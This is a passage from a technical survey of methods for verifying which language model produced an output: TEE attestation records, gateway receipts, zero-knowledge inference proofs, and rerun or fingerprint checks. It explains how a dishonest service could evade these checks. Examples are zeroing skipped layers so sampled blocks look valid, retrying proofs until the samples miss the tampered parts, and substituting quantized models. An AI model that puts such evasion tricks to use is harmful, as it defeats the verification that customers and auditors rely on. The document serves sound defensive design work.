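| `model_hash` | Hash of the model's files | Externally corroborable |
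| `model_hash_scheme` (optional) | Method for computing the model hash | Self-asserted |
| `request_hash` | Hash of the request | Externally corroborable |
| `response_hash` | Hash of the output | Externally corroborable |
| `attestation_doc_hash` | Hash of the hardware's quote | Attestation-corroborable |
| `enclave_measurements` | Copies of the TEE's measurement registers | Attestation-corroborable |
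| `policy_version` | Version of the rules that govern the program | Self-asserted |
| `sequence_number` | Running count of records since the program started | Self-asserted |
| `execution_time_ms`, `memory_peak_mb` | Running time and memory use | Self-asserted |
| `security_mode` | "production" or "evaluation" | Self-asserted |

Twelve of the 18 fields are self-asserted, including the model's name. A customer who wants to know which model wrote the review has to compare `model_hash` with a trusted value for model A. Although this field is "externally corroborable", the comparison confirms only that the record contains model A's hash, which a dishonest program could copy from a public website. To tell whether the program hashes the files it loads, the customer has to rely on the program's code, which they know through the measurement.

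A verifier that makes decisions about live services must reject a record whose `security_mode` field is "evaluation". It must not treat "production" as evidence of security, because a program designed to deceive would write that too. Tsyrulnikov recalls that an IETF working group removed a similar field from an earlier standard because a device's rating of its own security proves nothing.

AIR has no field for decoding settings such as temperature. The request hash covers settings that the customer sends, but nothing records which ones the program applied. Tsyrulnikov lists decoding settings as candidates for a later version and warns that they would be self-asserted.

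The request hash covers the whole request, including the instructions, as a single string, so the prospective customer in the security review can't match it to the firm's published commitment to its code. Tsyrulnikov also suggests that a later version could hash the parts of a request separately. This could solve the problem if the firm committed to its code in the same way.

### Tying the key to the hardware

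The signature on an AIR record is evidence about a TEE only if the verifier knows that the signing key belongs to that TEE. Otherwise, an attacker could pair a genuine attestation quote with a different key. AIR describes one way to bind the key to the TEE on Amazon's hardware and one on Intel's.

On AWS Nitro Enclaves, the program generates the key pair inside the TEE. It then requests a quote from the Nitro Security Module and places the 32-byte public key in the `user_data` field. The module signs the quote, including this field. The verifier follows the certificates up to Amazon's root certificate, reads the key from `user_data`, and confirms that the same key verified the record.

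Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) isolate a whole virtual machine. A TDX quote has a free field called REPORTDATA, which is exactly 64 bytes long. AIR needs to tie more data to the quote than would fit, so the program fills the field with a SHA-512 digest, which is also 64 bytes long:

REPORTDATA = SHA-512(label, platform, version, K_conn, K_sign, nonce, evidence)

The label serves the same purpose as the tags in AEX. The next two inputs identify the platform and the protocol version. K_conn is the public key the TEE uses to set up its encrypted connection, and K_sign is the public key that verifies AIR records. The nonce belongs to the session. The last input is a byte, which is 1 if a hash of further evidence about the platform follows and 0 if not.

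The verifier can't recover these inputs from the digest, so the service sends them with the quote. The verifier recomputes the digest and rejects the quote unless the result equals REPORTDATA. Most inputs are preceded by their length. Without the lengths, "ab" followed by "c" would produce the same digest as "a" followed by "bc", and an attacker could try to move the boundary between two inputs.

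On both platforms, the key must sign only AIR records. If the program also used it to sign login tokens, for example, an attacker might be able to pass off a signature made for one purpose as a signature for the other.

### The full check

To conclude that an attested program issued the record, a verifier has to do the following.

1. Check the record's format and signature before reading any field.
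2. Confirm that every required field is present and that there are no unknown or duplicate fields.
3. Obtain the quote that matches `attestation_doc_hash` and verify it against the hardware maker's certificates.
4. Confirm that this quote contains the key that verified the record, or a digest that includes it.
5. Compare each register in `enclave_measurements` with the quote, byte for byte.
6. Confirm that the record includes every register needed to identify the program.
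7. Compare the measurements with approved values, and reject a TEE in debug mode or one whose firmware is outdated or revoked.
8. Confirm that the record contains the verifier's nonce, or that its identifier has not appeared before. If both the quote and the record contain a nonce, the two must be equal.

Step 6 matters because the program chooses which optional registers to report. On TDX, the three required registers describe the platform, while the measurements of the application and its supporting software belong in two optional ones. A record could omit those two and still match the quote in every register it included. The verifier could then confirm that the TEE was genuine, but not what was running in it.

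Matching registers are also not enough without step 7, because they may accurately describe unacceptable software. In debug mode, the machine's owner can inspect the TEE's memory, so a key inside it is no longer secret.

A verifier that stops after step 2 has established only that the holder of some key signed a well-formed record. AIR calls this result "AIR-local" and forbids presenting it as evidence about a TEE.

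None of the procedure's mandatory steps compares `response_hash` with the output. The only check on that field is that it is 32 bytes long. Tsyrulnikov says elsewhere that a customer who has the output can make the comparison. A genuine record could therefore pass all eight steps while the firm displayed an edited review next to it. Software that checks AIR records needs to make the comparison compulsory.

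### What the verifier must assume

AIR depends on four assumptions:

- The hardware measures software correctly, isolates it and protects its own signing key.
- The program hashes the data it actually processed and fills in the other fields truthfully.
- The signing key belongs to the attested program, and the verifier checks this.
- The verifier can obtain the quote and check it against the hardware maker's certificates.

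The verifier can satisfy the last two conditions itself. The first depends on the chip maker, and AIR has no mechanism of its own for revoking a compromised platform. The second depends on the program's code. A measurement identifies that code exactly, but somebody competent still has to read the code and decide that it does what it should. A customer who accepts a measurement because the service published it gains little over a plain signature.

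### How much of AIR exists

Cyntrisec, Tsyrulnikov's company, has written a program that issues and checks AIR records, and a smaller checker in another programming language. The draft describes the main program as a demonstration. It passes its test suite, which includes 19 sample records, two valid and 17 invalid. The draft includes no implementation from another organisation, so it remains untested whether two independent teams would read the rules the same way.

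The team tried the program in February 2026 on Nitro Enclaves, on Google's cloud with Intel TDX, and on a Google machine that also had an Nvidia H100. It issued valid records on all three, but only the Nitro version enforces the complete check with a single quote. On the Google machines, `attestation_doc_hash` refers to a quote from start-up, while separate evidence ties the signing key to the TEE. Under AIR's rules, this split doesn't count as evidence about a TEE, so those records are only AIR-local.

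AIR also leaves out the GPU. A record covers only the TEE on the main processor, so even on the H100 machine the verifier has to check the GPU's attestation separately. This is a serious limitation for large language models, because GPUs do most of their computation. The Nitro test ran on a server type without a GPU, and the sample record in the draft is for MiniLM, a tiny model by current standards. The complete check has therefore not yet been shown to work for a model like the one in the security review.

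### A service that signs its answers

Phala sells access to models through a gateway that runs in an Intel TDX environment. The gateway forwards each request to one of several providers that run models in TEEs. The gateway signs a receipt for every answer with a certified key, much as AIR does.

Before sending a request, the customer's program sends the gateway a nonce of 32 random bytes. Phala's *Attestation report* describes the reply, which contains a quote and the gateway's public keys. The quote's REPORTDATA commits to the nonce and the set of keys. One key verifies receipts, and another belongs to the gateway's encrypted web connection. The customer's program accepts only a connection that uses the attested key, so an ordinary server can't sit in between and pass on somebody else's quote.

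The answer arrives with a receipt number, which the customer uses to fetch the receipt. According to Phala's *Receipt*, it contains the requested model's name, the time, a digest of the gateway's set of keys, and a list of events. The list includes these entries:

- `request.received`, with a hash of the request as it arrived
- `request.forwarded`, with a hash of the request as the gateway sent it on
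- `upstream.verified`, with the result of the gateway's check on the model provider
- `response.received`, with a hash of the provider's answer
- `response.returned`, with a hash of the answer that the gateway sent to the customer

An Ed25519 signature covers the whole receipt in the canonical JSON form that AEX also uses. The customer verifies the signature with the attested key and checks the first and last hashes against the exact bytes sent and received. If the hashes of the received and forwarded requests differ, the gateway changed the request.

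In Phala's older format, the signature covered only the request hash and the response hash, joined by a colon. Phala's *Signature* now describes this as a legacy format for existing programs and recommends the full receipt for new ones.

Phala's *Verify signature* warns that ordinary web clients check neither the quote nor the receipts. To get this protection, the customer needs Phala's verification library or a proxy program that performs the checks. The library described in Phala's *TypeScript SDK* also rejects an answer without a receipt number.

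A successful check also does not show that anybody has reviewed the gateway's software. The attestation report names a source-code repository, but the gateway supplies that name itself. Phala tells customers to obtain a list of approved releases independently and compare the measurement against it.

In the security review, the firm would have to give the prospective customer the receipt along with the exact bytes of the answer, because Phala releases the receipt only to the account that made the request. The customer could then confirm that the review came through the gateway unaltered but, as with AEX, couldn't check the request hash.

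The evidence is weakest on which model wrote the review. The receipt has no field for a hash of the weights, and the `upstream.verified` entry is the gateway's own statement. Phala's *Receipts and sessions* explains that the entry refers to a separate document containing the evidence the gateway relied on, which the customer can check independently. Providers differ in what that evidence covers. Phala cautions that a genuine GPU attestation doesn't by itself tie the GPU to the TEE that served the request. It also says the evidence doesn't generally establish where a model's weights came from, and that customers should treat an "unknown" entry on this point as unproven.

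## Third view: the computation itself must be proved

Attested hardware gives the customer weak evidence of which model wrote the review, and the customer must trust the chip maker. Under the third view, the record should be a mathematical proof that the committed weights produce this output from this request. A false claim should then fail the check even if the service is dishonest and an attacker has compromised its hardware.

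Song points out that this trust extends to the chip's defences against side channels, such as leaks through timing. Attestation also limits the service to GPUs with the right security features, which excludes AI chips such as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Re-running the computation avoids these problems, but customers of a closed model can't do this because they don't have the weights. Solberg (2026) adds in *Sable* that anyone can check a proof at any later time, relying only on cryptographic assumptions.

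Outside auditors have a similar need. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), workshop participants paid considerable attention to proofs of which model version is running, because an auditor's findings may not hold for a modified version.

The customer still has to trust the program that checks the proof, and needs a reliable source for the model commitment.

### How a short proof can cover a long computation

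1. The provider computes a commitment C to the model's weights and publishes it once.
2. When a request x arrives, the provider runs the model and keeps the numbers that each layer produces (the activations). The output is y.
3. The provider writes a public statement containing C, x and y. It claims that some weights W open C and satisfy F(W, x) = y, where F is the exact procedure for running the model.
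4. A program called the prover turns F into a long list of equations between the weights, the activations and the output. It commits to the activations so that it can't adjust them later, and then produces the proof π.
5. The verifier's program takes C, x, y and π, and accepts or rejects. It never receives W or the activations.

The prover combines the equations into polynomials, and the verifier compares these at a random point instead of checking each equation. Suppose the correct calculation gives 3t + 1, but a dishonest prover has committed to 5t − 7. Both equal 13 at t = 4 and they differ everywhere else, so the fraud goes undetected only if the random point is 4. Sable draws its points from about 2^124 possible values. Real proofs use more complicated polynomials and many rounds, which gives a dishonest prover more chances to pass, but Solberg still bounds the error at 2^-103 for the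 weakest round.

The prover must not know the point before it commits, so it derives the point by hashing the statement together with its commitments. This way, no verifier has to be online to send one.

These systems calculate with remainders after division by a prime number p, much as hours on a clock wrap around at 12. In Sable, p is 2,130,706,433. A dishonest prover could replace a correct result with one that differs from it by p, and the equation would still hold. Solberg prevents this by attaching bounds to every equation that keep both sides below p.

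A proof of this kind is succinct if it is short and quick to check compared with the computation. It is zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing about the hidden values, which matters to a company that sells access to a model but keeps its weights secret.

### What happens when somebody changes a word

The public statement includes the output, which the verifier's program copies from the text it received. If the software firm changes "serious" to "minor" in the security review and attaches the original proof, the statement's hash changes. The new hash gives different random points, and the values in the proof don't fit those points.

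The firm can't make a new proof because it doesn't have the weights. The service has them, but a new proof would have to satisfy the equations for the model's last step, where "serious" received the highest score. No activations can satisfy those equations for the committed weights and the word "minor". An exact proof therefore prevents both the firm and the service from substituting "minor", whereas a signature doesn't prevent the service from doing so, because it can sign any text. This applies only to the tokens that the proof covers, and some systems prove only part of a reply.

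As with AEX, the check requires the request, which contains source code the prospective customer doesn't have, so the customer would need an auditor. Song's statement contains the request itself, but in principle a statement could instead contain the firm's commitment to its code, with the code among the hidden values.

### FlashProve

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve on 2 November 2026. The team, which included researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with about 400 billion parameters. Maverick is a mixture of experts, so each token passes through only about 17 billion of those parameters. The prover works through the weights in segments, so it needs only one 80 GB GPU and about 290 GB of ordinary memory.

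Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports these results:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Proving speed on one Nvidia H100 with 24 CPU cores | About 110 tokens per second |
| Proof size for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
| Time to verify a proof | About 17 seconds on 24 CPU threads, 21 seconds on one |
| Time to commit to the weights | About 39 minutes |
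| Requests that one commitment covers | About 16 million |
| GPU time compared with vLLM, a common serving program | About 72 times as much, and 94 times at the heaviest load |

The speed is an average over many requests. Solberg notes that the prover reached it in batches of 24, and at that rate a full batch takes more than three and a half minutes. For a single request, *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a different verification method, cites 58.8 seconds to prove one token after a 1,024-token prompt.

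The comparison with vLLM covers only prompt processing, in which a model reads many tokens at once. Writing an answer usually takes more GPU time per token, so the overhead would probably be smaller for a request with a long answer.

FlashProve is still much faster than an earlier system called VerInf, which took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). At its average speed, FlashProve would take about nine seconds, although the two systems may have used different hardware.

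The commitment can't be reused indefinitely because each proof opens a few entries of the encoded weights. Song explains that, in any scheme that publicly opens the same encoded data, an outsider could eventually collect enough entries to reconstruct the data. FlashProve therefore limits each commitment to 688,127 batches, after which the provider must make a new one.

FlashProve is a research prototype. It handles at most 1,024 tokens, far too few for the source code of a payment product, and works only with mixture-of-experts models. It hides the model's weights but not its architecture. According to Infobae, Anthropic warns that the time it takes to make a proof could leak information about the weights.

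### What the team proved in Lean

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. The FlashProve team used it to prove three properties of the protocol:

- Completeness: an honest prover can convince the verifier.
- Soundness: a false statement fails, except with negligible probability.
- Zero knowledge: the proof doesn't reveal the hidden values.

The team also wrote a verifier in Lean and proved that it accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. This verifier is slow, so customers would normally use a faster one written in C++. The two agreed on every test proof, but the C++ program has no formal guarantee. In a serious dispute, a customer could run the Lean verifier as well.

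The prover has no formal guarantee either. A mistake in it shouldn't get a false statement accepted, because the verifier would reject the result, but it could expose the provider's weights. Help Net Security adds that Anthropic doesn't promise an exact match between the published paper, the protocol in Lean and the code that runs. Somebody still has to read the Lean statements and decide whether they express what a customer wants to know.

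### Why ordinary replies fail an exact check

FlashProve proves the output of an integer version of Llama 4 Maverick. Commercial services use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each step, so the order of the steps affects the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 twice and gets 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

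The order in which a GPU adds numbers can depend on the program it runs and on how many requests it handles together. Most of the resulting differences in the sums are tiny, but when two candidate tokens have almost the same score, a tiny difference can reverse their ranking. Every later token is then generated from different text. Converting the model to integers adds further differences because it rounds the weights and activations.

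The FlashProve team compared 192 stored replies from ordinary floating-point inference with the integer model. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none matched the integer model's top choice at every position. The team scored these replies without making and checking full proofs.

Solberg reports that the integer model's top choice differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If each position had an independent 6.8% chance of a mismatch, a 100-token reply would match throughout about once in 1,100 cases. Mismatches aren't independent, but the calculation shows why nearly every long reply would fail. The failures therefore don't show whether the provider used another model.

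The mismatch also creates a privacy problem. If an honest provider sometimes can't produce a proof, customers can observe these failures, which depend on the model's hidden activations. Song calculates that with one failure in 2^20 responses (about a million), an attacker who sends that many requests gains a real advantage in learning about the hidden values.

A provider can respond by loosening the rule for accepting a token, serving the integer model to customers, or proving the floating-point computation itself.

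### A looser rule for each token

FlashProve's default policy checks one token, the integer model's top choice after the text in the window. An optional scoring policy checks every token of a stored reply but doesn't require each one to be the top choice. Ticong reports no measurable speed difference between checking one token and checking all of them.

The looser policy can accept replies from ordinary servers, but its proof is weaker. It shows only that the tokens pass the chosen rule when the committed model scores them, and text from a similar model can also pass. In the security review, the integer model might give "serious" the highest score and "minor" a slightly lower one. A rule that tolerates small differences could then accept either word from the service. The firm still couldn't edit the review afterwards, because it would need a new proof.

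A customer who receives such a proof therefore needs to know how much deviation the rule allows and how often text from cheaper models would pass.

### Serving the integer model: Sable and DeepProve

Solberg's system, Sable, avoids the mismatch by having the service run the integer model for its customers. Sable exactly defines every rounding step and token choice. A proof covers the whole reply, including where it stops. It also covers random sampling, because the random numbers come from a seed that depends on the customer's nonce. FlashProve doesn't check sampling, and it accepts a truncated reply as a complete, shorter one.

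Solberg measured Sable on one Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 GPU, using models with 30 to 32 billion parameters.

| Model | Tokens | Proving time |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 | 92.5 seconds |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 | 398 seconds |
| Qwen3-32B | 4,096 | 121.8 seconds |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (mixture of experts) | 4,096 | 84.7 seconds |

A proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the same tokens in Sable's own integer engine. This ratio isn't directly comparable with FlashProve's, which uses vLLM as the baseline. At public GPU prices, a 4,096-token proof for Qwen2.5-32B costs about 6.4 cents. That would add little to the price of a security review, but a lot to the expenses of a chat service that answers millions of short questions.

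The integer model is somewhat less accurate. For Qwen2.5-32B, its top choice matches the 16-bit model's at 86.3% of positions, and its perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) is 8.3% higher. The effect on practical tasks seems smaller. Both Qwen3 models score within 1.6 percentage points of the original on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and within 1.7 points on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

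Sable's main limitation is that its proofs aren't zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights. Sable is therefore suited to open models, where anyone can download the weights and recompute the commitment. The proofs are also large, at 106 to 477 MiB, and take 19 to 56 seconds to check on one CPU core.

*DeepProve* is another open-source system that proves all layers of a language model, from the input tokens to the top-scoring next token. Its documentation lists GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Llama 2 as working models. These are older, and most versions of them are much smaller than the models used to test FlashProve and Sable.

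### FlashProve-Next: proving samples of the real computation

Song, an independent researcher, takes the third approach in FlashProve-Next. The service runs its usual floating-point program while added software records the numbers that pass between the steps. After the answer is complete, a separate program commits to this recording, which Song calls the trace, and then proves that a random sample of the steps is correct.

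The model commitment covers the weights, the number format, the hidden instructions and the rule for choosing tokens. A service that changed its hidden instructions to reduce reasoning effort would no longer match the commitment. Zhang and colleagues suspected that this kind of change caused the collapse in medical scores.

Each sampled step (a "block") gets its own allowance for rounding. The prover takes the inputs that the service's GPU actually used, calculates a reference result v̂, and compares it with the recorded result v. For most blocks, every number i in the result must satisfy

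|v̂_i − v_i| ≤ r_i

where r_i is the largest error that the declared hardware and number format could cause. For example, storing a number in the common bf16 format can change it by up to one part in 256. Because each block starts from the recorded inputs, errors from earlier blocks don't accumulate, and the allowance can stay small. In tests on five models, the check wrongly rejected none of about 1.85 million blocks of matrix calculations.

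The number of samples depends on how much bad computation the customer wants to detect. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, and at least half of the computation in a response is bad. Song weights the samples by cost, so each one misses the bad part with probability at most 1/2. The chance that 105 samples all miss is at most

(1 − 0.5)^105 = 2^-105

A dishonest service can try again, however. The samples come from a hash of the response and the commitments, so adding a new random value gives a different selection. Song allows for 2^64 attempts over the life of the service, which raises the chance of at least one success to at most

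2^64 × 2^-105 = 2^-41

This is about one in two trillion. Song's overall target is 2^-40, and the remaining half of that allowance covers other ways the proof system could fail.

A single set of samples would miss an obvious fraud. If the prompt has 10,000 tokens and the answer has 500, writing the answer accounts for only about 5% of the computation. A service could use a cheaper model for the whole answer and stay far below the threshold. Song therefore draws 105 samples from each of three pools: the computation on the prompt, the computation for the answer, and the choices of individual tokens.

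Lower thresholds require more work:

| Threshold | Samples per pool | Total samples | Approximate proving cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 105 | 315 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 205 | 615 | 1.95 times |
| 0.2 | 327 | 981 | 3.1 times |
| 0.1 | 691 | 2,073 | 6.6 times |

### What a threshold of 0.5 permits

The guarantee covers only responses at or above the threshold. Song states that, at a threshold of 0.5, a service could skip just under half of the computation in a pool, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still have the response accepted. That seems too pessimistic, because every sampled block must be correct. By the same formula as before, a response with 49% bad computation would pass a single attempt with probability 0.51^105, or about 2^-102.

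Small amounts of cheating are much harder to detect. If 5% of a pool is bad, the response passes on about one attempt in 220. If 1% is bad, it passes about 35% of the time. The service can discard failed attempts and try again, so these odds offer little protection against a determined cheat.

A single word matters in the security review. Suppose the answer has 1,000 tokens, and the service forces the model to write "minor" where the rule would have selected "serious". The model then continues normally, so only one token in 1,000 breaks the rule. All 105 samples miss it with probability 0.999^105, or about 90%. Song explicitly excludes such small changes from the guarantee.

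The software firm cannot edit the answer later without making the existing proof fail, because the hash that selects the samples covers the complete visible answer. FlashProve-Next therefore ties the proof to the exact text, although it checks the text's origin only approximately.

Song chose 0.5 because most ways of saving money affect a large part of the computation. Sending a request to a cheaper model makes every block of that response bad. In one measurement, reducing the precision of all matrix calculations produced bad blocks that accounted for 68% of the cost.

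Some shortcuts weaken this argument more. In one test, Song skipped half of a model's layers and recorded zeros as the inputs to the missing calculations. Multiplying any weights by zero gives zero, so the skipped blocks looked correct. This saved 38% of the computation, yet the check counted only about 0.01% of it as bad. Song now also counts a block as bad if it depends on a nearby earlier step that is bad, which raises the measured share of bad computation to 38%.

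A service can still use a related trick, which is to erase the model's internal data on the prompt from an early layer onward so that later layers process only zeros. Song estimates that this could save about 70% of the work on the prompt while the measured share of bad computation stays near 4%, but has not measured how it affects the quality of answers. Song excludes the trick from the guarantee, arguing that it requires a computation whose only purpose is to satisfy the proof system's checks. This exclusion is a serious gap because a service that wants to cheat has a strong incentive to look for such tricks.

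### How far FlashProve-Next has got

Song's complete tests use far smaller models than FlashProve's. A 153-sample proof for Qwen3-0.6B took 450.2 seconds on an RTX 6000D GPU and occupied 8 MiB. That many samples is enough only if someone outside the service supplies the random seed and the service gets at most 2^30 attempts. Song also ran the full 315-sample proof on this model. A test on Qwen3-4B used only a handful of samples.

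There is not yet a complete argument that the faster version, which produced the 450-second result, hides the weights. Song has used Lean to check much of the reasoning about errors, but the Lean proofs assume that the equations represent the computation correctly and that the commitment scheme is sound. The security argument also relies on an unproven assumption about Poseidon2, the hash function the system uses inside its proofs.

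## Fourth view: re-running or sampling the computation is enough

A proof of the whole computation takes dozens of times as much work as the computation itself. Under the fourth view, a record that takes much less work to produce is enough. The service commits to its output and to a small trace of how the model produced it. Later, someone with the right access repeats the computation, or opens part of the trace, and compares the result with what the service committed to. The service doesn't know which answers the checker will pick, so it risks getting caught whenever it fakes one.

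Random checks will probably catch a service that cheats routinely. If a service uses model B for 1% of its requests and an auditor examines 300 requests at random, the chance that at least one came from model B is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. A service that cheats on one request in a million will almost certainly escape the same audit. Random checks are therefore better evidence about a service's usual behaviour than about a single document, unless somebody checks that document.

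The service has to commit before it learns what the checker will examine; otherwise it could do honest work only on the parts it expects to be checked. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) describes a design in which the service commits to a summary of the model's internal state at every position before the checker asks about any position. This adds 224 bytes per request and at most 2.1% to the running time when the service handles 32 requests together.

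### Why a rerun rarely matches exactly

Sending model A the same request again and comparing the two answers usually fails as a check because of rounding, which is also why ordinary replies fail an exact proof. Using a different type of GPU adds further differences. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites an experiment in which a large Qwen model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always taking its top-scoring token, and produced 80 different answers. Answers from mixture-of-experts models can also vary because other customers' tokens can affect which experts a token passes through.

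*LLM-42* (2026) reports that when two runs have produced the same text so far, their next tokens nearly always agree, so most of the visible difference follows from the first mismatch. A checker can avoid this effect by feeding the finished answer to the model instead of generating a new one, so that the model predicts each token from the preceding text the service delivered. Processing an existing answer is also faster than generating one, and Karvonen and colleagues put the gain in throughput at three to five times. Small numerical differences remain, which the designs below either tolerate or try to eliminate.

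### TOPLOC: a fingerprint for every 32 tokens

TOPLOC (January 2025) tolerates them. Its record is a compressed sample of the model's activations. For Llama-3.1-8B, the last hidden layer produces 4,096 numbers per token. Uncompressed, at two bytes each, the numbers for 32 tokens would take up about 262 kilobytes, far too much to attach to a chat reply.

1. For every 32 new tokens, the service keeps only the 128 largest activations in the last hidden layer, together with their positions. Rounding is unlikely to change which activations are the largest by much.
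2. It fits a polynomial through these 128 pairs of position and value, and puts the polynomial's coefficients in the record. With two bytes per coefficient and two bytes for a number used in the encoding, this takes 258 bytes.
3. The checker runs the claimed model once over the prompt and the finished answer, and finds the 128 largest activations in its own run.
4. It evaluates the polynomial at those positions and compares the results with its own values. If enough of them are close, the answer passes.

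With only two activations, the polynomial would be a straight line. Suppose the service found the value 10 at position 3 and 18 at position 7. The line through them is v = 2p + 4, so the record holds the numbers 2 and 4. A checker with the same model also finds its largest activations at positions 3 and 7, where the line gives 10 and 18. A different model might have a large activation at position 5, where the line gives 14, a value unrelated to either model's activation there.

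The TOPLOC paper reports that its method caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision tested, without a false alarm, across several types of GPU, and that checks ran up to 100 times faster than the original inference. Karvonen and colleagues object that TOPLOC uses a single threshold for all models, which misses smaller deviations such as quantization (storing numbers at lower precision to save memory and time). The problem seems to be the threshold more than the fingerprint, because when they fitted the threshold to each model, TOPLOC's fingerprints also exposed 4-bit quantization within a few tokens.

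*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a real use of TOPLOC. The project trained a reasoning model with the help of computers whose owners it had no reason to trust. Validators checked randomly chosen batches of these computers' work, rewarding valid batches and penalising invalid ones.

A fingerprint shows that the text and the activations are consistent, but not that the model generated the text. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a service could write anything, run the correct model over it and get a perfect score, so a service could still pass off another model's answer as the correct model's.

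### DiFR: checking the choice of each token

Token-DiFR tests the choice of each token. A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the sampling program adds random noise to the scores so that the highest-scoring token isn't always chosen. The noise comes from a random number generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. A checker who knows the seed can therefore reproduce the noise and predict the token.

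For each candidate token i, the checker computes

z_i = ℓ_i + T · g_i

where ℓ_i is the logit, T the temperature and g_i the noise. The checker expects the token t̂ with the highest z. If the service delivered token t*, its score is

δ = z_t̂ − z_t*

The score is zero when the tokens agree, and a cap keeps rare extreme values from dominating the average.

Suppose the temperature is 1 and, at one position in the security review, "serious" has a logit of 8.0 and noise of 0.3, while "minor" has a logit of 7.0 and noise of 0.9. The totals are 8.3 and 7.9, so the checker computes "serious" as the expected word. If the review contains "minor" instead, that position scores 0.4.

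In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The checker averages the scores over many tokens and compares the result with honest runs on trusted machines. The only extra data the service must provide is the seed, and it doesn't need to change its software if it uses a common serving program such as vLLM.

Activation-DiFR works more like TOPLOC. The service multiplies each activation vector by a random matrix that it shares with the checker. This reduces thousands of numbers to a handful while roughly preserving the distances between vectors. The checker does the same in its own run and measures the distance between the two short vectors. Activation-DiFR needed 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same detection accuracy.

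Karvonen and colleagues measured detection by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen dishonest batch scores worse than a randomly chosen honest one, which runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. When a service secretly quantized Qwen3-30B-A3B to 4 bits, Activation-DiFR reached an AUC above 0.999 from two output tokens, while Token-DiFR needed 300. With false alarms held below 1%, Activation-DiFR needed slightly more tokens, scoring 0.985 at two and 1.000 at four.

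Smaller changes took more tokens to detect. Token-DiFR typically needed between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens to detect quantization of only the KV cache (the model's stored data on earlier tokens). When the honest runs came from a mixture of GPU types, it didn't detect a temperature increase from 1.0 to 1.1 on the same Qwen model even after 10,000 tokens, though it could when the checker and service used the same setup. Activation-DiFR can't check sampling.

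These figures describe whole batches, and a change to a single word is harder to detect. In the tests with Llama 3.1 8B, the checker's sampling rules excluded about 0.04% of the tokens that an honest service had produced on the same type of GPU. An honest 1,000-token review therefore has about a one-in-three chance of containing a token that the rules forbid, so one forced "minor" could easily pass for noise. This is why Token-DiFR can't replace a signed hash of the text, which would immediately expose a one-word edit by the software firm.

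Karvonen and colleagues also tried Token-DiFR on five public services that offered Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025. They collected about 500,000 tokens from each, requesting a temperature of zero, which removes the noise and the need for a seed. Groq and Silicon Flow scored close to what they advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more, but Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older prompt format, which probably explains much of the gap. A difference found by the test therefore doesn't prove that a service cheated. A dishonest service could run the genuine model only when the temperature is zero, so an audit of ordinary traffic requires the service to accept the customer's seed and disclose how it samples.

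### EigenAI: making the rerun exact

*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) removes the numerical differences instead of measuring them. If two honest runs always produce identical bytes, the checker needs no threshold and can detect one forced word as easily as a different model.

The customer signs a request that fixes everything that could affect the result:

req = (container digest, GPU type, driver version, decoding policy, seed, prompt commitments)

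The container digest is a hash of the complete software package, and the prompt commitments cover any outside documents. The operator, meaning the company that runs the model, produces the output out and signs a receipt:

receipt = (H(req), H(out), model_id, chain_id, da_pointer)

σ = Sign(operator's private key, receipt)

The last two fields identify a blockchain and the place in a public data store, EigenDA, where the operator put the encrypted request and output. The paper isn't consistent about the fields. One table adds the GPU type, while one procedure signs only the two hashes and a time. There, the signature protects the model's identifier only if the request includes it, and the formula for req above omits it. An implementation should use the longer receipt to prevent relabelling.

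Exact repetition imposes strict conditions:

- The checker must use the same model of GPU as the operator.
- Both must run the same container, the same driver and the same version of CUDA, Nvidia's software for GPU computing.
- Their programs must add numbers in a fixed order, which rules out some of the usual fast routines.
- Both must use the same seed and decoding rules.
- The GPU's memory must correct its own errors. Faulty memory caused mismatches during testing.

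Alves and colleagues ran 1,000 prompts on two separate machines with Nvidia H100 GPUs. Every hash of the prompt, logits and tokens matched across 10,000 runs. No hashes matched between an A100 and an H100, although the logits differed by only about one part in ten million. The special matrix multiplication routines ran at 95% to 98% of normal speed.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) relaxes the requirement that the checker have the same hardware. Cankaya found that common serving programs already give repeatable results if the checker knows enough about the original run and the software avoids certain operations whose order varies. An emulator reproduced the results of several Nvidia GPUs bit for bit without access to the same hardware. The service would have to record more about each run, but the checker could use rounding errors to identify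 which hardware and software produced the answer.

EigenAI accepts each result unless someone challenges it within a set period. In a full challenge, a committee of verifiers reruns the request inside TEEs, which obtain the decryption key only after attestation. If fewer than two-thirds of the votes match the operator's output, the operator loses a deposit. A dispute therefore relies on attested hardware for privacy, as in the second view, and on the committee for its outcome. Alves and colleagues assume that honest verifiers hold at least two-thirds of the deposits.

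The deposit is supposed to make cheating unprofitable. If an operator gains G from a false answer, loses S when caught, and faces a challenge with probability π, cheating has a negative expected value when

(1 − π)G − πS < 0, or π > G / (G + S)

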